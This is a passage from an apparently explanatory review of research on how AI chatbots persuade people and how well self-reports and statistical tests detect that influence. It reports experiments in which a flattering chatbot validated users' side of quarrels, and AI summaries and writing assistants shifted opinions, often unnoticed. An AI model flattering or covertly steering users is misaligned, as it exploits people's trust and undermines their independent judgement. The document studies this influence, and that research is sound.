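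A smaller role for trust would fit the results well. Suppose that lowering someone's trust by one standard deviation lowers their belief that they were right by half a standard deviation. The labels should then have reduced that belief by 0.08 to 0.09 standard deviations, and the estimates were 0.08 and 0.09. However, estimates this small could easily be due to chance, and the results for repairing the relationship show no such pattern. The experiment is good evidence that flattery doesn't work mainly through trust, but it can't show that trust plays no part.

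### Could feeling understood be the route?

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work by making people feel understood, validated and cared for, a feeling the labels did not change. They measured perceived understanding as part of a six-item scale based on work by Yin and colleagues, who found that people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from an AI. The basic notice probably had no such effect here because everyone could already guess that the chatbot was an AI.

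The experiment didn't test this suggestion, though it is plausible. The labels changed neither the feeling nor the AI's influence, but they also left many other things unchanged, including the AI's arguments. Ibrahim and colleagues offer other explanations. People may have thought the warning applied to other users, or the warning may have made them falsely confident that they understood the system.

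Santoro and colleagues' listening experiment is a reason for doubt, since good listening didn't make a canvasser's story more persuasive. But those canvassers listened without taking the participant's side, whereas the flattering AI told people they had done nothing wrong. Four of the six items on the scale measure whether people felt validated, affirmed, seen or accepted by the chatbot, and someone could easily give high scores because the AI had agreed with them. To separate understanding from agreement, researchers would need a chatbot that restates a person's side of the quarrel accurately and warmly, then tells them they should apologise.

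### How much people thought they had learned

Another kind of rating looks much more promising. In the petition experiments, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues asked people how much they agreed, from 0 to 100, that they had learned new information from the conversation. They then compared the average answer for each version of the AI with that version's effects.

Versions from which people reported learning more also tended to change attitudes more. Across the 15 versions in the first experiment, the correlation between average reported learning and the effect on support for the petition was 0.87. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second, it was 0.85. The researchers planned this analysis in advance only for the second experiment, so its similar result lends some support to the first.

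Self-reported learning didn't predict the effect on signing, with correlations of −0.15 and −0.16. The table adds approximate 95 percent intervals, calculated with the same formula as before.

| Outcome | First experiment (15 versions) | Second experiment (8 strategies) |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and support | 0.87 (0.65 to 0.96) | 0.85 (0.36 to 0.97) |
| Learning and signing | −0.15 (−0.62 to 0.39) | −0.16 (−0.78 to 0.61) |

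Even with so few versions, the link with attitudes is clearly positive. For signing, the data don't rule out a moderate link in either direction.

How much people say they learned may predict attitude change because it reflects the information the AI supplied. In the *Levers* experiments, conversations that contained many facts were also the most persuasive. But these ratings can't distinguish learning from the feeling of having learned, and people who heard false claims for the first time might give equally high scores.

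Part of the correlation may also come from how the researchers built the versions. In the first experiment, two of the three types of instruction told the AI to supply information, and the third was picked at random from 200 persuasion prompts. If information raises both reported learning and support, differences between a few groups of similar versions could produce a high correlation. The measure might then be less useful for choosing between two versions that both rely on facts.

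### Why averages say little about individuals

The correlation of 0.87, like the earlier one between support and signing, is across versions of an AI, not individuals, so the people who reported learning most may not be the ones who changed their minds. The table shows an invented experiment with three versions and three people talking with each.

| Version | Learning scores | Change in view | Average learning | Average change |
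|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30, 40, 50 | 4, 2, 0 | 40 | 2 |
| B | 40, 50, 60 | 6, 4, 2 | 50 | 4 |
| C | 50, 60, 70 | 8, 6, 4 | 60 | 6 |

The correlation across the three versions' averages is 1, but within each version it is −1, because the people who reported learning the most changed the least. This could happen if committed supporters enjoyed learning new facts but already had views near the top of the scale. When all nine people are pooled regardless of version, the correlation is zero.

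Real experiments needn't contain such a reversal for the two levels to differ. Individuals usually vary far more than the averages of different versions do. Suppose learning scores have a standard deviation of 25 among people using the same version, while the version averages have a standard deviation of only 5. For changes in view, suppose the figures are 15 and 1. If learning and change are unrelated among people using the same version, a correlation of 0.87 between versions produces a correlation among all individuals of about

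0.87 × (5 ÷ 25.5) × (1 ÷ 15) = 0.01.

Including differences between versions, the total spread of learning scores is 25.5, while the total spread of belief changes is still about 15. Self-reported learning could therefore be excellent for ranking versions of an AI but almost useless for identifying the people the AI persuaded.

### Why a real link can look weak

Random error in the measurements could make a substantial link between individuals' ratings and their changes in view look weak. A weak correlation would therefore not be enough to conclude that people's ratings have little to do with whether the AI influenced them.

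Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that comes from real differences between people rather than random error. A good attitude scale might have a reliability of 0.85. The change in score from before a conversation to after it is usually much less reliable. Subtracting one score from the other removes most of the real differences, which are the stable opinions people had all along, but the random errors don't cancel because they differ each time.

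If ρ is the reliability of the scale, r is the correlation between the two sets of scores, and scores are equally spread out both times, then

reliability of the change = (ρ − r) ÷ (1 − r).

Suppose the two scores each have a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 1 and a reliability of ρ, and the correlation between them is r. The change from one score to the other then has a variance of 2(1 − r), of which 2(1 − ρ) is error. The remaining 2(ρ − r), divided by the total, gives the reliability of the change, (ρ − r) ÷ (1 − r). With a reliability of 0.85 and a correlation of 0.8, the change has a reliability of (0.85 − 0.8) ÷ (1 − 0.8), or 0.25. Three quarters of the variation in people's changes is therefore error, even though the scale itself is reliable.

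The noise weakens any correlation with a rating:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the change × reliability of the rating).

If the measure of belief change has a reliability of 0.25 and the rating has a reliability of 0.9, a true correlation of 0.5 would be observed as 0.5 × √(0.25 × 0.9), or about 0.24. Researchers would need about 135 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that correlation, compared with 29 if they could measure everything perfectly. A study with 50 people could easily miss it, so a weak observed correlation is little evidence that ratings and belief change are unrelated.

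Measurement error can't fully explain a near-zero correlation between ratings and belief change if the conversation changed some people a great deal and others not at all. In that case, people's scores before the conversation predict their scores afterwards less well, which makes the measured change more reliable. If the correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.6 instead of 0.8, the change has a reliability of about 0.63, and a true correlation of 0.5 between ratings and change would appear as about 0.38.

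Errors can also make the observed correlation between ratings and belief change higher than the true one. The formula assumes that errors in the rating are unrelated to errors in the measured change in belief. But someone who is in a good mood, or wants to please the researchers, might rate the AI generously and also move their final answer towards its position.

Averages over many people contain much less random error because individual mistakes largely cancel out. This is another reason self-reported learning could predict differences between strategies so well, even if the answers revealed little about each participant.

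### Which ratings are worth using

Of the ratings in these experiments, only self-reported learning has closely tracked changes in attitude, and only when researchers compared the averages for different versions of an AI. A developer with 20 versions of a chatbot could ask people how much they learned and use the average answers to choose which versions to test first against a control group. Those answers would be a poor guide to which versions get people to act.

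Ratings of quality, enjoyment and trust shouldn't be used to judge whether a conversation changes people's beliefs. Flattery raised these ratings in some comparisons and lowered them in others. Describing who wrote the advice, or warning people about it, changed the ratings without detectably changing the advice's influence. A safety team that tested only the best-liked versions of a chatbot could miss a disagreeable one that changes people's views.

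None of these ratings has yet proved a reliable sign that an individual changed their mind. Perceived objectivity came closest, but people rated it after reading the advice. Perceived understanding remains untested as a cause of influence because none of these experiments varied it separately from agreement.

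## Whether people can tell that their views have changed

Ratings of an AI are an uncertain guide to its influence. Researchers can instead ask people whether the AI changed their minds, but the answer is an opinion about cause and effect, because people have to guess what they would otherwise have thought. Measuring their attitudes doesn't require them to make that guess.

### Answering a different question

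During the 2017 election for a US Senate seat in Alabama, a polling firm asked 575 registered voters whether allegations of sexual misconduct made them more or less likely to support the Republican candidate, Roy Moore. Twenty-nine percent said "more likely", and more evangelical Christians said this than said "less likely". Graham and Coppock point out that the voters who answered "more likely" may only have meant that they supported Moore anyway.

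The poll used the change format, which asks people directly whether something made them more or less favourable. Graham and Coppock argue that this format invites response substitution, in which people answer a different question from the one they were asked. A diner who liked the service but hated the food may call the service terrible if that is all the restaurant asks about. Similarly, a voter asked how their support has changed may instead report how much support they have.

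Graham and Coppock tested whether people use questions about how their views have changed to express approval or disapproval. If they do, giving them an earlier chance to express it should alter their answers. Participants read a short profile of Tony Cornish, a former Republican state legislator from Minnesota whom few people outside his district had heard of. The profile included a Democratic colleague's accusation of sexual harassment. One randomly chosen group then said whether the accusation made them more or less likely to support him. Another group answered the same question, but first said how likely they would be to support him. The share of Democrats who said the accusation made them less likely to support Cornish was 87 percent in the first group and 63 percent in the second.

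Across nine such tests, asking about the level of support first reduced the share of people reporting any change by about 10 percentage points. *Errata On Graham and Coppock (2021)*, a correction notice for the article, reports reductions of 13.5 points among Democrats, 7.9 among Republicans and 2.2 among independents. A smaller effect among independents would make sense, because they have less party feeling to express, but the estimate for them is too uncertain to show that the effect was smaller.

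### Asking people to imagine the alternative

Graham and Coppock propose replacing the change format with a counterfactual format, which asks what a person's view would have been without the information or event. It divides the task into two questions. People first give their current view, then imagine that they didn't know the information and answer again. The estimated effect is

Y(1) − Ỹ(0),

where Y(1) is the view they report and Ỹ(0) is their guess at the view they would otherwise have had. The estimate is correct only if the guess is.

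Researchers can test the format against an experiment in the same study. In the Cornish case, they gave the accusation to a random half of a third group, and everyone rated their support on a seven-point scale. The difference between the two halves is the ordinary experimental estimate. Each person then imagined how they would have answered if they had been in the other half, which gives the counterfactual estimate.

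| Method | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Change format: percent "more likely" minus percent "less likely" | −85 | −5 |
| Change format, after a question about level of support | −61 | −30 |
| Counterfactual format (points out of 7) | −0.49 | −1.07 |
| Randomised experiment (points out of 7) | 0.02 | −2.01 |

The experiment shows that the accusation hurt Cornish badly among Republicans and hardly at all among Democrats. Most Democrats would probably not have voted for him anyway, so he had little support among them to lose. The change format suggests the reverse, with a large loss among Democrats and almost none among Republicans. The counterfactual format correctly shows that the larger loss was among Republicans, but it puts that loss at about half its measured size and shows a loss among Democrats that the experiment didn't find.

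The groups in this example were small, with 53 Democrats and 37 Republicans answering the change question on its own, but the pattern also appears elsewhere. Graham and Coppock tested ten pieces of information separately on Democrats and Republicans, giving 20 comparisons. The change format gave an effect in the opposite direction from the experiment in 12 of them, and the counterfactual format did so in 3. According to the errata, neither the counterfactual nor the experimental estimate could be distinguished from zero in two of those three cases. The third case was Cornish among Democrats.

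One of the clearest failures of the change format involved a list of provisions from the 2017 tax law. Among Republicans asked in this format, 70 percent said the list made them more supportive of the law and none said less supportive. Among Democrats, 58 percent said less supportive and 12 percent said more. The experiment found only small effects in both parties, neither statistically significant. Respondents seem to have been reporting what they already thought of the law.

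### One respondent, two formats

Graham and Coppock gave the formats to separate groups, so this example uses an invented respondent, Ana, to show how the same person might answer both. Ana lives in the city described earlier, where an AI argues against closing the centre to cars. After the conversation, she rates her agreement with the closure at 74 out of 100. Without the conversation, she would have said 80, although nobody, including Ana, can observe that number. The true effect of the conversation on her rating is −6 points.

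A researcher asks Ana, "Did this conversation make you more or less supportive of closing the centre to cars?" Her support has fallen, but she still favours the closure, found some of the AI's points irritating and wants her support to count. She answers "more supportive", so the researcher wrongly records an increase.

If the researcher uses the counterfactual format instead, Ana first gives her current agreement as 74, which lets her express her support. The researcher then asks how she would have answered without the conversation, and she guesses 76. The estimated effect is 74 − 76, or −2. This is in the right direction but misses two thirds of the effect, because Ana underestimates how much she agreed before the conversation.

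Graham and Coppock cite long-running surveys in which people remembered their earlier attitudes as closer to their present ones than they had been. In their own data, the counterfactual estimate differed significantly from the experimental one in 6 of the 20 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about one. They therefore describe the format as a measure of what people believe about causes and don't claim that it measures the effect itself.

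Asking people how they would have answered if they hadn't known about an event is mainly useful when everyone already knows about it and no control group is available. In late 2019, Graham and Coppock asked 4,034 Americans how strongly they supported impeaching Donald Trump, and how they would have answered if they hadn't known about his dealings with Ukraine. Seventy-two percent gave the same answer twice, and the average difference was only 0.16 points on a seven-point scale. The data don't show how many of the 72 percent had decided that the news made no difference, as some probably had, and how many repeated their first answer because imagining the alternative was too hard, as others may have done.

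### Whether persuasive messages seem persuasive

Researchers sometimes ask people to rate how convincing a message or speaker seemed, instead of asking whether their own views changed. This rating is called perceived persuasiveness. Advertisers and health campaigns often use it to choose between drafts because it is much quicker than running an experiment on each one.

O'Keefe (2018), in *Message Pretesting Using Assessments of Expected or Perceived Persuasiveness*, collected 151 pairs of messages with both audience ratings of persuasiveness and a measure of actual persuasion. The higher-rated message was more persuasive in about 58 percent of pairs, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. The margin of error is about 8 points. The ratings therefore help very little in choosing between two drafts.

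AI researchers also ask people to rate how persuasive a conversation was. Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, had 480 people in Japan discuss healthy eating with an AI that was trying to improve their habits. In three of the four versions, the AI was also trying to persuade a second AI, Yuu, in the same chat. Yuu objected at first, and in two versions it gave in at the third of five turns. When Yuu gave in, participants rated the conversation as more persuasive and their attitudes changed more.

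The rating and the attitude measure agreed here, so a researcher with only the ratings would have reached the same main conclusion. But agreement in one experiment is weak evidence for the ratings, because a researcher using ratings with almost no information in them would still pick the right message more than half the time. Researchers learn more by collecting both measures and recording the direction of any attitude change. For 93 conversations, *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) scores movement towards the chatbot's position as positive and movement away from it as negative, alongside a rating of perceived persuasiveness. Data like these can show when someone called a chatbot convincing but moved away from its position.

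People can also notice that an AI is trying to persuade them without knowing whether it succeeded. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), participants rated how much they agreed that their conversation partner was trying to influence their opinion, and the average was 4.87 out of 7. Over the same conversations, average support for the policy they were discussing rose from 50 to 61 out of 100. Many participants recognised an attempt to persuade them, but they could have given the same rating if their views had not changed.

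### Shoppers and AI summaries

Three experiments and interview studies from 2026 compare the effect people thought an AI had on them with its actual effect. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison. In it, 278 American adults considered buying four products for a friend, including a camera and a dog leash. For each product, participants read the seller's description, then either an AI summary of customer reviews or four of the reviews themselves, and finally whichever they hadn't yet seen. They rated the product from 1 to 5 at every stage. The researchers had edited real Amazon summaries to make them clearly positive or negative.

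This gives each source a score for influence:

influence = (rating after − rating before) × direction of the source,

where the direction is 1 for a positive source and −1 for a negative one. If a shopper's opinion of the camera falls from 4 to 2 after a negative summary, the summary scores 2. AI summaries moved people's opinions of the products by an average of 0.64 points in the expected direction.

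Participants also ranked the sources by helpfulness. They placed the AI summary above the reviews in 15.6 percent of cases, but the summary had influenced them more in 27 to 28 percent. Wang and colleagues describe this as about twice as often, though the ratio is nearer 1.8. In about 28 percent of cases, people ranked the reviews higher when the summary had influenced them more, and they made the opposite mistake in only about 5 percent.

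These percentages can't all be based on the same set of cases. If the summary had been more influential in only 28 percent of all cases, and people had misjudged it in 28 percent, they would never have credited it correctly, but some did. The researchers may have left ties out of one calculation. If the ranking and error figures do cover the same cases, the summary was more influential in about 39 percent of them. Either way, people underrated the AI's influence.

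The ranking was about helpfulness, however, and a shopper could reasonably find detailed reviews more helpful even if a vague summary was what put her off a camera. AI summaries also influenced people much more when they came before the reviews, while the reviews influenced people about equally in either position. So people who overlook a summary's influence may be forgetting how much the first thing they read mattered, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Wang and colleagues also had not planned this part of the analysis in advance.

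### Writers who felt in control

An AI's influence may be harder to notice when its words become part of your own text. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who had just written about whether social media is good for society. An AI had suggested ways to continue whenever they paused for about two seconds. The researchers had randomly set the AI to favour or criticise social media, and they told people this only after the interview. During the interview, they replayed the writing session and asked people what they had been thinking at each point.

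The writers generally felt in control because they could always reject or edit a suggestion. One denied being influenced, saying that "in the end I chose not to use some of its suggestions". Rejecting suggestions isn't good evidence of this, because rejected suggestions could also affect what people wrote. Two other writers disliked the AI's suggestions and argued against them, so the suggestions still determined their subject.

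Several people recognised that their views had shifted. One had planned to concentrate on the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong". Another said the AI had partly convinced them that the disadvantages were greater. But people said this while watching a recording of themselves writing, and they might have noticed less without it.

The interviews can't show how far anyone's views moved, since nobody knows what these 19 people would have thought otherwise. Bhat and colleagues also analysed logs from 1,291 writing sessions in an earlier experiment, which had a control group of 462 people who wrote without AI. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than the control group did, while people with the favourable one wrote more about global connections. The typical writer with an assistant took only 28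 words of a 112-word essay directly from it. This is strong evidence that the assistants changed what people wrote about, but it doesn't show that they changed people's opinions. For that, Bhat and colleagues rely on the earlier experiment's finding that opinionated assistants also shifted people's attitudes afterwards, often without their awareness.

People sometimes readily credit an AI with influencing them. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), participants reported using the AI's suggestion in 37 of the 47 responses where they had one, and many expected that their answers would have been different without it. But those questions were about a piece of text, and it is easier to admit that an AI supplied a phrase than that it changed your opinion.

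People may have trouble telling that their views have changed partly because they see themselves as unusually hard to persuade. In 1983, the sociologist W. Phillips Davison described how people expect the media to influence others more than themselves, which he called the third-person effect. If every user of a chatbot thinks it affects them less than it affects the average user, some of them must be mistaken. The effect also makes public concern about AI persuasion hard to interpret, because people who say they are worried may be thinking only of its effect on others.

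### Investors who noticed some of it

*Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) provides the best evidence that people can recognise an AI's influence. The researchers asked 240 Americans with investing experience to rank three anonymous drug companies as long-term investments, discuss the ranking with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and rank the companies again. The AI argued for one of the six possible rankings, which the researchers assigned regardless of the participant's own. All three companies were reasonable choices, so moving towards the AI's ranking didn't mean moving towards a correct answer.

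The researchers varied two kinds of personalisation independently, with 60 people in each of the four combinations. In one, the AI matched its writing style to the participant's personality. In the other, it connected its arguments to facts about the participant's life, such as their job, income and values. The recommendation and the evidence stayed the same. The table shows results for people with and without each kind.

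| Outcome | Personal style: without | Personal style: with | Personal facts: without | Personal facts: with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their ranking | 40.8% | 53.3% | 35.0% | 59.2% |
| Felt influenced by the AI (1 to 7) | 4.79 | 4.86 | 4.46 | 5.20 |

Arguments built on facts about the person led more people to change their rankings and made people feel more influenced. Matching the AI's style to the person had no reliable effect on either. Neither kind of personalisation had a detectable effect on the seven other ratings, which included trust, likeability and the quality of the replies.

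People with less investing experience also felt 0.85 points more influenced than people with more experience. They changed their rankings more often too, but that difference wasn't statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

Other results are less encouraging. People whose first ranking was further from the AI's tended to move further towards it, with a correlation of 0.40. But the correlation between starting distance and feeling influenced was only 0.12, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. The correlations differ partly because people who already agreed with the AI couldn't move closer to it, but could still feel influenced when it confirmed their choice.

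The set-up also made influence unusually easy to notice. During the conversation, the screen showed each person's first ranking beside the AI's, and a few minutes later they ranked the same three companies again. They could see whether they had switched and only had to decide whether the AI was responsible. Someone who talks with a chatbot about immigration over several weeks has no such record of their earlier views.

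### What self-reports can still do

Self-reports are easy to collect. A company can add a question to the end of a chat without running an experiment or denying anyone the product. Self-reports can also give more precise estimates than an experiment. For Cornish, the standard error among Democrats was 0.11 for the counterfactual estimate and 0.32 for the experiment. Among Republicans, it was 0.17 and 0.33. Researchers who want to compare many small groups of users may therefore be tempted to use self-reports.

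However, a precise estimate can still be wrong. The 95 percent interval around the Republicans' counterfactual estimate runs from about −1.4 to −0.7, which excludes the experimental estimate of −2.01. Asking more Republicans would narrow the interval around the same mistaken figure, whereas a larger sample in an experiment with a control group brings the estimate closer to the true effect.

Self-reports carry some information about influence. In the shopping experiment, people tended to rank a source higher if it had influenced them more, with correlations of 0.22 to 0.25 for each source. They correctly named the more influential source in about two thirds of cases, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the reviews were usually more influential and someone who always named them would also have been right more than half the time. In the stock experiment, the average answers did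 distinguish the kind of personalisation that changed decisions from the kind that didn't.

Asking people can also reveal whether they object to the influence, which comparing them with a control group can't. Two users may both move 5 points towards an AI's position, one of them grateful for the information and the other angry about a hidden agenda. A company or regulator has good reason to care about that difference. But complaints are likely to come mainly from people who disagree with the AI. In the writing interviews, someone who disliked social media noticed that the suggestions were suspiciously positive and found them annoying. People whose assistants agreed with them came to trust the suggestions, and two eventually accepted some without reading them to the end.

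### Errors in both directions

Self-reports can't be corrected by adding or subtracting a fixed amount, because people err in both directions. They tend to overstate the effect of events they feel strongly about. Democrats who disliked the tax law said that reading about it had turned them further against it, and Republicans who liked it said that reading about it had made them more supportive, but the information had little effect on either group. People more often understate the effect of tools they use. Shoppers underestimated how much AI summaries influenced them, and writers took their ability to reject suggestions as proof that the suggestions hadn't influenced them.

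This pattern has exceptions. Most Republicans said that the accusation against Cornish made no difference to their support, although it had lowered that support by about 2 points out of 7. The evidence on tools is also weaker, because the shoppers ranked helpfulness and there were only 19 writers. People may answer the two kinds of question differently simply because a question about a scandal lets them take sides, while one about an assistant seems to challenge their independence.

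After a political conversation with a chatbot, people may report a change in their views that didn't happen or miss one that did. Suppose an AI argues for stricter gun laws, and a survey then asks users whether it changed their minds. A committed supporter may say it made her more supportive when she already supported stricter laws as strongly as possible, while a man whom the AI moved somewhat towards stricter laws may insist that he made up his own mind. If 30 percent of users report a change, the true share could be higher or lower, and the 30 percent may not include the people whose views actually changed.

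## What unchanged policy views show about an assistant's influence

People are poor judges of whether an AI changed their minds, so researchers have good reason to rely on measured attitudes. In the gun-law experiment, views on gun policy changed about as much with the assistant as without it. Argyle and colleagues word this carefully in their results, reporting "no evidence that the AI assistant generated any more attitude change" than ordinary conversations did. In the summary at the front of the article, they make the stronger claim that policy positions "were unchanged by the intervention". David Wingate, one of the researchers, also said in BYU News' *AI-powered chat assistance elevates online conversation quality, BYU study finds* that the rewordings didn't change participants' viewpoints.

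An experiment can fail to detect a change in people's policy views, so "the experiment detected no change" is a weaker claim than "the assistant didn't change people's views." Whether the stronger claim is justified depends on how large a change the experiment could have missed.

### Reasons to accept the result

Argyle and colleagues predicted before collecting any data that policy views would not change, so they can't have tried to change them, failed, and later claimed that this was the aim.

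A large effect on policy views is also unlikely because the assistant reworded messages without changing their topic, and a politer message about background checks gives the reader no new reason to change their mind about them. Other experiments support this reasoning. Good listening didn't make canvassers more persuasive. *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate* (Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen, 2025) found no evidence that the arguments in the Copenhagen experiment changed political attitudes, even though they improved the debate.

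Writers could also refuse the assistant's suggestions, and they turned down about a third of them. This option protects only the writer, who sees both versions and can send her own. Her partner sees just the message that arrives and doesn't know another version existed. It was the partners' ratings of the conversation that went up, so the writers' freedom to refuse is little reassurance about how the assistant might have influenced the partners.

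### How a weak experiment can confirm the prediction

Registering a prediction stops researchers from changing it later, but a prediction of no effect can still easily seem right if the sample is small, because a small sample will probably miss an effect even if there is one. Researchers who predict an effect need a large enough sample to detect it, or they will probably look wrong.

Suppose an assistant moves people 3 points towards stricter gun laws on a scale from 0 to 100, and people's answers have a standard deviation of 25. The table shows how often an experiment would find no statistically significant effect. Researchers who had predicted no effect might take that result as confirmation, even though their prediction is false.

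| People in each group | Chance of finding no significant effect |
|---|---|
| 50 | 91% |
| 500 | 52% |
| 2,000 | 3% |

Even if the prediction were false, an experiment with 50 people in each group would seem to confirm it nine times out of ten. With 500 in each group, about the size of the groups in the gun-law experiment, it would still seem to confirm it slightly more than half the time. Such a result is therefore weak evidence for the prediction.

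### Deciding how small is small enough

No experiment can show that an effect is exactly zero, because every estimate has some uncertainty. Researchers can show that an effect is too small to matter, but they need to choose the smallest effect that would matter, called the smallest effect of interest, before they see the data. Otherwise, someone whose interval ends at 2.1 points could decide afterward that only effects above 3 points matter.

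An equivalence test then checks whether the effect is inside the limits. Suppose researchers estimate that an assistant moved opinion by 0.5 points, with a standard error of 0.95. The test uses a 90 percent interval:

0.5 ± 1.645 × 0.95 = −1.1 to 2.1.

If the researchers had set limits of 3 points in either direction, the whole interval would fall inside them, and they could conclude that any effect is smaller than 3 points. If they had set limits of 2 points, the top of the interval would fall just outside, so the test would fail. They then couldn't rule out an effect larger than 2 points, but they wouldn't have shown that there is one.

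The interval is 90 percent because an equivalence test consists of two tests, one for each limit. With limits of 2 points, the researchers have to reject both an effect of +2 or more and an effect of −2 or less. Each test allows a 5 percent chance of error, which leaves 5 percent outside the interval at each end. Here the estimate is 1.5 points, or 1.58 standard errors, below the upper limit, and it needed to be at least 1.645 standard errors below.

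An ordinary significance test of the same numbers gives a null result, whichever limits the researchers chose. The two kinds of test can also disagree in the other direction. If the estimate is 1 point with a standard error of 0.3, the assistant's effect on opinion is clearly different from zero, but the 90 percent interval runs from 0.5 to 1.5, so researchers with a limit of 2 points could still call the effect negligible.

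The right limit for a chat assistant depends on how much influence would be a concern. AI conversation partners in the *Levers* experiments moved opinion by about 10 points, so a limit of 3 points would be enough to show that an assistant has less than a third of that influence. But door-to-door canvassers had effects equivalent to only about 2 points, and campaigns still pay for canvassing. With a 3-point limit, researchers could call an assistant harmless even if it were as persuasive as a good canvasser. A stricter limit also makes sense for an assistant in a popular messaging app, because a 1-point shift among millions of users could matter in a close election.

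### How opposite movements cancel out

An average can also stay the same while many people change their views. Suppose supporters of stricter gun laws rate their support at 80 out of 100 and fall to 75 after talking with opponents, while the opponents rise from 20 to 25. With equal numbers on each side, average support is 50 before and after, even though everyone has moved and the gap between the two sides has shrunk from 60 points to 50.

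A larger sample wouldn't reveal this, because the average effect really is zero. What matters is how the researchers code each person's change:

- Signed change counts movement towards stricter laws as positive and movement away from them as negative.
- Absolute change counts only the distance moved, in whichever direction.
- Change towards the partner counts movement towards the other person's side as positive and movement away from it as negative.

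The table shows what researchers would find with each coding.

| What happens | Supporter | Opponent | Signed | Absolute | Towards partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two sides move closer | 80 → 75 | 20 → 25 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| The two sides move apart | 80 → 85 | 20 → 15 | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| Both move towards stricter laws | 80 → 85 | 20 → 25 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Researchers who use only signed change would miss both the reconciliation in the first row and the growing hostility in the second. With only absolute change, they would see that people had moved, but the three rows would look identical. They could tell all three apart by using signed change together with change towards the partner.

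Some newer experiments avoid the problem by measuring how extreme people's views are or how far apart the two sides are. Hruschka and Appel measured extremity, so they could detect that a chatbot's counterarguments had moderated people on both sides. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* measured the polarization of opinions.

In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), arguing for one's own side against an AI reduced this polarization by 0.43 standard deviations compared with writing an essay without an AI. The effect was smaller when that side conflicted with the person's own attitude. Comparisons that pooled the different AI dialogues were less conclusive, partly because of limited statistical power. Pooling can therefore hide an effect even when researchers have coded the change well.

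### What the gun-law experiment could have missed

Argyle and colleagues used absolute change, at least in the preprint. In the journal article, they call the outcome "the level of substantive change", which fits this coding. They give no confidence interval for the result in the main text and put the details in an appendix.

Absolute coding solves the problem of cancellation, but it makes a modest shift in one direction very hard to detect. People's answers go up and down between surveys for many reasons, and absolute coding counts all of these movements. If an assistant nudges everyone towards their partner, people who were already moving that way move further and people who were moving the other way move less, so the two changes largely offset each other in the average.

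A simple model shows how large the problem could be. Suppose scores in the control conversations move at random, following a bell curve centred on zero, and the average distance moved is 9 points, as in the preprint. The standard deviation of the movements is then about 11.3 points. Suppose also that the assistant shifts everyone 3 points towards their partner's side, and that each group has 525 people.

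| Coding | Control group | With the assistant | Difference | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute change | 9.0 | 9.3 | 0.3 | ±0.8 |
| Change towards partner | 0 | 3 | 3 | ±1.4 |

Researchers using absolute coding would usually miss the 3-point shift. If they coded the same answers as change towards the partner, the shift would be obvious. The real figures would differ somewhat from the model's, since two people in the same chat may change by similar amounts, and ordinary conversations may already bring opponents closer together, which would make absolute coding a little more sensitive. Still, a null result with absolute coding is weak evidence against a modest influence.

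Unchanged policy views are better evidence against a large influence. In the same model, a 10-point shift towards the partner would raise the average distance from 9 points to about 12, but the preprint reports 8. The assistant almost certainly didn't change views on gun policy as much as AI conversation partners changed views in the *Levers* experiments.

Short chats make small effects even harder to detect. If the assistant shifted only the 44 percent of participants who had full-length chats, and moved each of them by 3 points, the average shift across all participants would be 1.3 points, which even the better coding could miss.

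Argyle and colleagues have put the anonymised survey answers and chat texts in a public archive, so other researchers could recode the changes and calculate the interval without repeating the experiment. Until someone does, the best reason to think the assistant had little effect on policy views is that it gave people no new arguments, and the null result adds only a little support.

### Applying the test to warning labels

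Ibrahim and colleagues set a smallest effect of interest, 0.15 standard deviations, before they tested whether warning labels protect people from a flattering chatbot. They also registered how they would interpret each label's result. If the largest improvement inside the 95 percent interval was below 0.15, the result would support their prediction that the label made no meaningful difference. If every value in the interval was an improvement, the prediction would be wrong. Any other result would be inconclusive.

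An improvement meant feeling less sure of having been in the right or being more willing to repair the relationship. The table applies the rule to all six results, each given as a difference from the no-label condition in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Label | Estimate | 95% interval | Largest improvement in the interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | Chatbot is an AI | −0.05 | −0.15 to +0.06 | 0.15 | Too close to call |
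| | May flatter you | −0.08 | −0.19 to +0.03 | 0.19 | Inconclusive |
| | May flatter you, with harm | −0.09 | −0.20 to +0.02 | 0.20 | Inconclusive |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | Chatbot is an AI | +0.03 | −0.08 to +0.14 | 0.14 | No meaningful improvement |
| | May flatter you | +0.06 | −0.05 to +0.17 | 0.17 | Inconclusive |
| | May flatter you, with harm | −0.01 | −0.12 to +0.09 | 0.09 | No meaningful improvement |

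None of the labels had a significant effect, but only two of the six results clearly support the prediction. A third has its limit at 0.15, but the published figures are rounded, so the exact limit could be slightly above or below that. Three of the four results are inconclusive for the two labels that warned about flattery, which were the labels that changed people's opinion of the chatbot.

Ibrahim and colleagues therefore go beyond their own rule when they write that none of the labels reduced people's susceptibility to the advice. They are more accurate in the abstract, where they write that the warning "does not reliably reduce" the chatbot's influence. The evidence is strongest for the label about flattery and harm, which didn't meaningfully increase people's willingness to repair a relationship. It remains unclear whether either warning made people less sure they were right.

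The rule is stricter than a standard equivalence test because it uses a 95 percent rather than a 90 percent interval. Using 90 percent intervals would change little. The label that only identified the chatbot as an AI would pass on both outcomes, and the plain flattery warning would be almost exactly at the cutoff for repair. Both flattery warnings would still be inconclusive for people's belief that they were right, with limits of about 0.17 and 0.18.

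The researchers had planned for about 700 people in each group, enough to have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.15. To rule out an effect that large, they needed an estimated improvement below 0.04, because the margin of error was about 0.11. An estimate that low would occur about three quarters of the time if a label had no effect, but less than half the time if it had a trivial effect of 0.05.

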